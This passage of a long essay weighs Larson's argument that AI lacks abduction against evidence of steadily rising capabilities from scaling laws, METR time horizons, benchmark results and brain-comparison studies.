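3. Deduction, induction and abduction are distinct. None of them reduces to another, and combining two does not produce the third.
4. Nobody has a theory of abduction that a programmer could turn into a program.
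5. Therefore progress on narrow tasks is not progress towards general AI.

In the Independent Institute reviewer's shorter version, computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abduction, which nobody knows how to program. This conclusion only concerns the present, so Kurzweil could have accepted it in 2021 without changing his predicted date of 2029. To say anything about where current methods lead, Larson has to show that no amount of deduction and induction will produce abduction.

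If Larson can show that, his conclusion is stronger than Dreyfus's. Dreyfus argued from a pattern of early success and later stagnation, so a long run of successes would count against him. Larson expects narrow successes, which he calls "low-hanging fruit", to continue, but thinks even an impressive run of them would make no progress on the problem of abduction. In his review for Mind Matters, William Dembski compares AI researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because that is where the light is.

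Most researchers who study reasoning would agree that people use abduction, but they disagree about what it is. The Independent Institute's reviewer cites the philosopher Igor Douven, who says that both its exact form and its standing as good reasoning remain controversial. Larson uses the word for Copernicus's revolution, common sense, and even recognising an azalea. The reviewer suspects that it has become a catch-all for human intelligence. Such a broad meaning would make it easy to argue that general intelligence needs abduction, but harder to argue that machines have none, because software can recognise an azalea too.

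Larson defends the third step on logical grounds. He told TechTalks, in *Abductive inference*, that the three types of inference are "formally distinct", so no combination of two could give the third. The bean table supports his claim about the form of arguments, but critics deny that this limits what a trained network can learn to do.

Larson overstates his case on the fourth step. According to The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022), he writes that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to program abduction, and that no one is working on it. But Broad notes that part of the AI community is working on it. Larson knows this, because he discusses two of the attempts and says they don't count.

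### Abduction in name only

Researchers developed abductive logic programming in the 1980s and 1990s. The programmer supplies rules and a list of assumptions that the program may make. Given an observation, the program looks for assumptions on the list that, together with the rules, imply the observation without producing a contradiction. Suppose the rules are that rain makes the street wet and that a burst hydrant does too, and the list contains "it rained" and "a hydrant burst". The program works backwards from a wet street and returns each as a possible explanation. Larson told TechTalks that such systems were only reformulations of logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction".

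A Bayesian network can also judge which explanation is more likely. It is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it rained and a 1% chance that a hydrant burst, that the two are independent, and that either would certainly wet the street. The chance of a wet street is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.99), or 20.8%, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) ÷ P(wet) = 1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.208 ≈ 96%

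This is sensible until, in the example TechTalks uses, you notice that the sun is out and the pavement is dry, which rules out rain. The network has only one cause left, so its probability for a burst hydrant rises from an initial 1% to 100%. You look down the road, see a parked street-washing tanker, and realise what happened. An engineer could have added an entry for "some other cause", but the network still would not have identified the tanker.

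Larson classes Bayesian networks as a variant of induction and describes these attempts as "abduction in name only". Both methods select explanations, which is part of what Peirce meant by abduction. But they don't come up with explanations that nobody had listed, which is the part Larson cares about most.

Larson calls the habit of trying to do without abduction the "inference trap". Researchers found hand-written rules too rigid, so they turned to data. When data alone proved inadequate, some combined the two, as IBM did in Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Larson thinks such hybrids can be useful. When he spoke to TechTalks, he was trying to improve search and question answering by combining language models like GPT-3 with knowledge graphs, which are stores of linked facts. But he expects any mixture of deduction and induction to fail at open-ended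 tasks such as understanding language.

Larson rejects the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that researchers should rely on methods that improve with more data and computation. He argues that a system that learns from data can only make inferences that are in some sense already in the data, and that people routinely make inferences that are not.

### What Larson leaves open

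Larson therefore rejects present methods as a route to general AI but leaves open whether it is possible, saying only that no path to it is known. Dembski thinks that on Larson's view there may be no way to achieve it, with present methods or any others, but he adds that the book treats general AI as a live possibility throughout. In his essay on why he wrote the book, Larson says he ignores questions about machine consciousness and asks only how machines could draw conclusions from knowledge and observation.

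Larson has been less definite about emergence than his argument requires. The Critic's reviewer quotes him as calling it "a profound mistake" to hope that abduction will emerge from a large enough network of deductive and inductive programs. But when FARSIGHT asked whether intelligence might emerge in computers as they became more complex, he said he had no strong scientific position on the question. If he has none, he can't rule out that larger versions of present systems will do what smaller ones could not.

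Several of his admirers go further than he does. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* asserts that some of the necessary thought processes "are just not computations, period". The Critic's reviewer believes that human intelligence will turn out not to be wholly algorithmic, and says that Larson believes this too. He may privately believe it, and the Independent Institute's reviewer left one of his talks thinking that he had grown more pessimistic about the whole enterprise. But the five steps don't depend on this belief, and they work just as well if the mind is an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

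### How reviewers received the book

Many reviewers liked Larson's book. Law & Liberty's reviewer called it excellent, and The Critic's thought that by the middle of it the fantasy of general AI was "well and truly dead". Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books (2021), found it convincing that general AI is beyond the capacity of machine learning. She pointed out that Aiva, a program that composes music, can't drive a car. She had also asked GPT-3 for an essay on the future of humanity, and thought the result sounded sophisticated but was vacuous. Her evidence has become outdated faster than Larson's argument, because language models are now much more capable and much less narrow.

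Mind Matters has been the most persistent promoter of Larson's argument. Dembski called his case "devastating" there and wrote at least seven posts about the book, and the site also publicised Larson's interviews and conference talks. Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Dembski is one of that movement's leading researchers. Mind Matters says it writes from a perspective that values the unique capabilities of human beings, so its enthusiasm is only weak evidence that Larson is right. But its link to intelligent design doesn't count against him, because his argument doesn't depend on a designer and he himself says that nature produced general intelligence.

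Some critics think Larson concedes too much to the people he attacks. William Hasselberger, reviewing the book for The New Atlantis, objects that abduction is still a way of solving a problem, so Larson has kept intelligence within the bounds of logic. Much of human life has no set objective. People make friends, read novels and begin conversations without knowing where they will lead. To understand *Othello*, they need to understand love, jealousy and betrayal, and Hasselberger thinks they know these partly from their own experience. He quotes Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". But if general AI means being able to do the full range of intellectual tasks, a machine that explained *Othello* well without caring about anyone in it would still qualify. Hasselberger gives a good account of what a machine might lack, but he would have to show that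 a machine without it couldn't explain the play well.

Broad praises the chapters on language but is surprised that they hardly mention bias. Google Translate picked whatever was more common in its data, so it could call a female doctor "he" just as it chose the wrong meaning of "pen". She thinks such errors would have helped Larson's case. She also wonders whether intelligence depends on touch, smell and taste as well as on language and reasoning.

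Reviewing the book in *The Wire Science*, Viraj Kulkarni considers Larson's central argument solid but complains that he divides people into heroes and villains and dismisses anyone who disagrees with him. In the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, Cox (2024) objects that Larson never asks whether general AI is a desirable goal, and that he plays down what learning from data has already achieved in areas such as scientific discovery and medicine. Writing after the release of ChatGPT, Cox judges it premature to focus on the limits of such systems when they seemed so far from reaching those limits.

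## The case that capabilities are rising steadily

People who argue that capabilities are rising steadily usually start from Richard Sutton's case for computation, which Larson rejects. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation have outperformed designs built on human knowledge by a large margin.

He gives four examples. Chess researchers spent years writing programs that drew on human understanding of the game, and then Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching on a massive scale. The researchers complained that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants who used statistics beat entrants who supplied knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Computer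 vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, and later dropped them for neural networks.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, but too slowly to make much difference within a typical research project. Researchers therefore work with a roughly fixed amount of computation, and adding human knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve a program. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, and someone with a simpler method and far more computation overtakes them. He thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows.

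This counts against attempts to derive AI from a theory of the mind. Sutton wrote that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Kurzweil's experience fits that view, since neural networks that assumed even less replaced the Markov models behind his theory of the brain.

But in all four of Sutton's examples, people had already defined the task and what counted as success, such as a won game or a correct transcript. Larson argues that AI fails where nobody has done that. Sutton also doesn't claim that predicting text is the right way to learn, so someone can accept his lesson and still doubt that language models lead to general AI.

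### How prediction improves with size and data

Sutton's lesson doesn't tell anyone how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Researchers at OpenAI began to measure this for language models in 2020. They advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to check that advice, and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They summarised their results in a formula, known as a scaling law:

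L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average penalty of −log p that the model incurs for each token it predicts.
- N is the number of parameters, the weights and other numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited text. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

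The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the error worse. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind had two models that took about the same amount of computation to train. Gopher was large and had relatively little text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and had more than four times as much. The corrected formula gives these predictions:

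| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Gopher's size lowered its loss by about 0.03, but its shortage of text raised it by nearly 0.06. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, as Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

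Further gains take much more computation. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times the computation, and its predicted loss would be 1.886. No amount of computation would bring the loss below 1.817.

The formula is more reliable for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text than for predicting what a much larger budget will achieve. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter as the budget changes, as long as a and b are nearly equal. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the loss of large models poorly from the results of small ones, and that the errors grew with the gap in computation. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than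 50 papers on scaling laws, showed that ordinary choices in fitting the curve can change the conclusion.

Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a small model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run.

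The formula also leaves out two newer ways of using computation: reinforcement learning, and the long intermediate working that models such as OpenAI's o1 have written out since 2024. Sutton could claim both as examples of his lesson, since the first is a form of learning and the second is close to search.

### Why prediction might require general ability

A model sometimes has to work something out to give the right token a high probability. Suppose a story includes Haugeland's example, in which someone left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, and continues "By morning the". A model that takes "it" to mean the bathtub will predict the wrong noun. A model also has to work something out to predict the answer at the end of a sum, the next move in a printed chess game, or the murderer's name near the end of a detective story. Text records the results of a great deal of human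 thinking, so a perfect predictor would have to reproduce much of that thinking or do something equivalent.

Real models are far from perfect, and training rewards anything that lowers the loss, including memorised phrases and facts. The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens can be predicted without reasoning. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a model learns enough arithmetic to raise the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. An ability could appear or fail to appear without anyone noticing it in the loss, so researchers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

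### Measuring tasks in human time

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a common cycle in which models soon get nearly everything on a test right, someone writes a harder test, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a way to avoid this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR rates every task by how long it takes a skilled person, so a ten-second task and a ten-hour task can be placed on the same scale.

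METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

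The first four rows below come from the revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered some of these figures slightly. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
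| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In METR's January figures, the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Some of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks, because METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

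The other difficulty, reflected in the table's widening intervals, is that METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated". Since May, its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR insisting that its warnings about noise in the estimates are meant literally.

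METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a horizon of about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Critics had called Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast too cautious, and in January her median guess for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours.

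The cost of scaling up reinforcement learning is one reason to expect a slowdown. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it by increasing the budget by 9%. Once it uses half the budget, doing ten times as much requires a budget 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when the January figures came out, predicted that the pace of progress would fall for this reason in 2026 or 2027. According to The Information, the pace had not fallen by November.

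### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Models are still unreliable on long tasks, but they are improving. Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, and METR's horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. If k is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a 4-hour horizon at 80% and one of less than 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. The horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

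Failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always succeeded on could rely on it for those, but without that knowledge they would have to check everything.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, praises the care that went into METR's tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph* but thinks the graph rests on a flawed premise. He objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty and to the choice of a 50% success rate as the threshold. Human time is an odd measure of difficulty for a machine, and it works only for comparing tasks of a similar kind. A person needs hours to multiply two 100-digit numbers and a fraction of a second to recognise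 a friend, but for most of the history of computing, machines could do the first easily and the second not at all.

Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A computer scores every task, none involves other people, and mistakes along the way do little harm. METR acknowledges most of this. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software development at areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. The similar growth supports the claim that progress is broad, but the different starting points mean that a week-long horizon in programming is a poor guide to how long a task the same model could manage elsewhere.

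### An index, a mathematics test and a broken benchmark

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests in its Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give these scores for the best models of their time: 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The top score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by nearly 25 in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra.

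Progress sped up around 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Epoch puts the recent rate at 14 points a year on its index. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI gets 16.4 from its own version of the index for the period since August 2025. A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but forecasters use a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's estimates, though the agreement is partly to be expected because the rule was derived from models METR had already measured.

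The steepest rise of all came in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

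The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch issued a second version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, a mathematician who lost marks only on those would still have scored 58%. The models of 2025 scored 5%, mainly because they couldn't solve the problems.

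SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in published software, and developers long quoted it as the main measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of it, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty checks lowered scores and the leaked problems raised them, so nobody can tell how much of a rise in scores came from better coding.

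No single test is therefore enough to show that capabilities are rising steadily. The continuity view relies on rising scores across many tests with different faults, which are harder to dismiss than a rise on one. But a computer can mark the answers to nearly all of these tests. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Scores could rise on a hundred such tests without showing whether models have gained what Larson thinks they lack.

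### Naam's comparison with real work

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the trend lines greatly overstate what AI can do in work outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that, at 80% success, Google's agents can manage tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's about sixteen. Extrapolating METR's trend using the Capabilities Index gives a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

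These are the best data so far on ordinary use, but they are less bleak than Naam's figure of sixteen minutes suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon is much longer when measured at 50% success than at 80%. Even at 50%, though, it would be a few hours at most, far short of a working week.

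Part of the remaining gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Staff may also hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, and iXBT reports that OpenAI itself warns of this. That would hide some of the progress. The rest probably arises because real work is messier than METR's tests, as METR's critics had already argued.

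Naam is also sceptical of claims that progress is accelerating again. The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

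Outsiders can't check the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

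The continuity view requires only steady growth, not acceleration, so it doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument. Naam's data count against predictions of superhuman machines next year, but they give Larson little support, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on real tasks in seven months.

### If present methods need a new idea

Critics often grant that the trends are real but expect them to stop, because they think general AI needs a new paradigm, a basic approach that nobody has yet found. They tend to assume that general AI is therefore a long way off. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputes this assumption in "New Paradigms Won't Save You", an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. According to readers discussing it there, one of his points is that the laboratories are content to keep scaling while scaling works, but if it began to fail, they could all start looking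 for a new approach at once and would find one if it existed.

Reasoning models were a real change of method. They arrived while scaling was still improving models, and the Capabilities Index rose faster afterwards. This gives some support to the view that the trend may well include further new ideas.

The best reply in that discussion draws on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an imitation learner can't become a continual learner. A person in a new job keeps learning for years, but developers freeze a language model's weights before release, so whatever it picks up later has to fit into the text it is working from. If Byrnes is right, neither more text nor longer notes will make up for this, and nobody can predict how long it will take to overcome. Readers who agree with him think a continual learner would need a different design from the start.

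Others answer that reinforcement learning already changes a model's weights through its own attempts, and that companies freeze the weights for practical reasons. For example, a firm whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again every few months when a better model came out. But as one reader points out, changeable weights are not enough, because an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need somebody to show it a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and nobody would put up with that. Byrnes believes that developers can't produce real continual learning by modifying the later stages of training, though he says his article doesn't argue for this.

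Alexander is right that needing a new idea doesn't mean AI will take decades, but it doesn't mean AI will take only a few years either. Japan's Fifth Generation project had money, talent and a ten-year deadline, and its researchers did not find what their logic machines lacked. Today's laboratories can test ideas much faster, on hardware that already exists, and Sutton's examples suggest that computing power has often been scarcer than ideas. Whether these advantages are enough to find the missing idea soon depends on what it is, and a critic who can't describe it can't estimate the delay any better than the laboratories can.

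## Whether the success of neural networks supports brain-inspired theories

Critics who expect present methods to stall often can't say what idea is missing. People who favour brain-inspired designs can at least suggest looking for it in the brain, and they cite neural networks as proof that copying the brain works. Sutton's admirers draw the opposite lesson from neural networks, because the networks improved most once engineers stopped building in theories of how people think. The history of the field gives some support to both views.

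### What engineers took from the brain

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are active, unless an inhibitory input blocks it. With two inputs, the unit computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one. Inhibition supplies "not", so a network of these units can work out any expression in basic logic. The units did not learn. In 1949 Donald Hebb suggested that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together, and Rosenblatt's perceptron later adjusted its own weights.

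Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, go back to experiments on cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex and found some that responded only to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others responded to the same edge anywhere in a small area, as if each were pooling the signals of several edge detectors. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1980 network, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar one to read handwritten postcodes. A convolutional network slides one small detector across the whole image, reusing the same weights at each position. A detector five pixels square has 25 weights, while connecting all the pixels of a 28-by-28 image separately to each of the detector's 576 positions would take more than 450,000. The brain can't literally reuse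 weights this way, since neurons in different places have their own synapses.

Reinforcement learning has the best claim to a two-way exchange. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method called temporal-difference learning, partly from theories of how animals come to expect a reward. The learner keeps a prediction V of the reward still to come, and corrects it using an error. Leaving out the discount for distant rewards, this is:

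error = reward just received + V(next moment) − V(now)

Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1. At first the learner predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error occurs at the light and the juice produces none. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, which fired in a burst at unexpected juice, later fired in a burst at the light, and paused when expected juice did not arrive. In 1997 he and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, explained his recordings with this equation. The exchange continued in 2020, when researchers at DeepMind and Harvard found signs in mice of a newer algorithm, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average.

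The success of neural networks gives only limited support to Kurzweil's and Hawkins's theories. Engineers borrowed a unit, a wiring pattern for vision and a learning signal, none of which came from a theory of general intelligence. They have also dropped some of what they borrowed. Vision transformers, which Monty's makers used for comparison, don't build in Hubel and Wiesel's wiring pattern, yet they match convolutional networks when trained on enough images. The pattern seems to have reduced the number of training images networks needed rather than given them an ability they could not get another way.

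### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Language models learn by backpropagation, and few neuroscientists believe that the brain uses it in the form engineers do. The difficulty lies in how it assigns blame. A unit in a middle layer has no correct answer of its own, so its error has to come from the units it sends signals to:

error of a unit = slope × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

The e's are the errors of the units that this unit feeds, the w's are the weights, or strengths, of its connections to them, and the slope is how sharply its output responds to its input. If the slope is 1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, the unit's error is 0.08 − 0.20, or −0.12.

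A computer running backpropagation can look up any weight it needs, but a neuron sends its pulses one way, and nobody knows how information about the strength of the synapses at the far end could get back to it. The brain would seem to need a second set of connections running backwards, and would have to keep their strengths matched to the first set's as learning changed both. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists further problems: backpropagation needs separate forward and backward phases, error signals coordinated across the whole network, and simultaneous updates in many layers.

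One reply is that the brain may use a rough approximation of backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections. The network still learned, because its forward weights adapted to the random ones, but in later tests the method did much worse than backpropagation on difficult images. Other researchers have designed networks that settle into a stable state and then change each weight using only signals available at that connection. Under some conditions the changes are close to those backpropagation would make. These networks usually have to run many times before each update, so they are of little use to engineers, but they leave open the possibility that the brain learns in a similar way.

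If the brain uses an approximation of backpropagation, Hawkins overstates the difference between its learning and a neural network's. If it doesn't, neural networks have succeeded with a rule that evolution did not produce. Supporters of brain-inspired designs may hope that the brain's rule is better. According to the LessWrong essay, though, a rule that suits slow, noisy cells with only local signals has no obvious advantage on a chip without those limits.

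Attention has even less basis in biology, despite its name. A person reading a novel remembers earlier chapters only roughly, whereas a transformer, the attention-based design that most language models use, can compare each new token with all the earlier ones in its context. For a million tokens, that means about 500 billion pairs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes compressing the stored record of earlier tokens to make contexts of that length practical. It justifies its main design changes by their efficiency, speed of learning or numerical stability. The largest model it describes also uses only about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, which resembles the sparse activity of the cortex. The most likely reason for the resemblance is that computation and nerve impulses both use energy.

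### Predicting brain activity from a language model

A network could still end up working like a brain even if its designers never meant it to. The usual evidence is a "brain score". *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) describes a standard way to compute one:

1. Volunteers read or listen to a text in a brain scanner, and researchers feed the same text to a language model.
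2. The researchers record the activity in one layer of the model and average it over the words that fall within each scan.
3. They fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's response from the model's activity, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't merely fit noise.
4. They apply the formula to scans they held back, and report the correlation between its predictions and the measured response.

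Scans are noisy, so researchers often divide a model's score by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the highest score possible with that data. If one group of listeners' responses predict another group's with a correlation of only 0.3, a model that reaches 0.3 scores 100%. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports the score of each model's best layer, a common practice that makes a high score by chance more likely because there are several layers to choose from.

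In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. In some of the data, the best transformers explained nearly all the variance that wasn't due to noise, and models better at predicting the next word tended to score higher. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein's group recorded brain activity from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast, and GPT-2 predicted the activity at many of the electrodes. Many people took such results to mean that the brain also understands language by predicting words.

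Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested that interpretation on 112 people who had heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided each brain into 416 regions and tried to predict the activity in each. The models succeeded across a wide network of regions in all three languages, so the basic finding is solid. But the explanations fared badly:

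- If a model's layers matched successive stages of processing in the brain, different layers should predict different regions best. The pattern hardly changed from layer to layer.
- If understanding words in context were the source of the match, transformers should clearly beat older word lists that give "pen" the same numbers in every sentence. They did so only inconsistently.
- If prediction were the source, a layer's score should rise and fall with measures of how well it predicts. It did not.

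Yang's group thinks the scores mainly reflect stable facts about word meanings that both systems encode. For instance, people talk about Tuesday and Wednesday in similar ways, so any system that learns from language will represent them similarly. The group's scanner took one picture every two seconds, which may have blurred some effects of context. Electrodes record faster, and at some of Goldstein's sites GPT-2 explained activity that the older representations could not, although the older representations also predicted activity at many sites.

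Other recent work suggests the same. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) warns that a model's activity can predict a brain's because both track the timing or frequency of words. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to resemble brain recordings less. For six participants, the resemblance dropped significantly, while the model's ability to predict text did not change significantly. The loss might still have harmed other skills, but predicting text well evidently doesn't require close resemblance to brain recordings. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models and found that their middle layers matched the brain better than the last layer, which is closest to the predicted word.

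### A workspace that nobody designed

Some evidence for convergence comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity rather than correlate it with brain scans. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel, outside awareness. A thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which the other processors can read it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a similar workspace in Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

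They looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. To find it, they measured how a tiny change in a layer's activity would alter the model's final state, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J for each layer, and it turns the layer's activity h into a ranked list of words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

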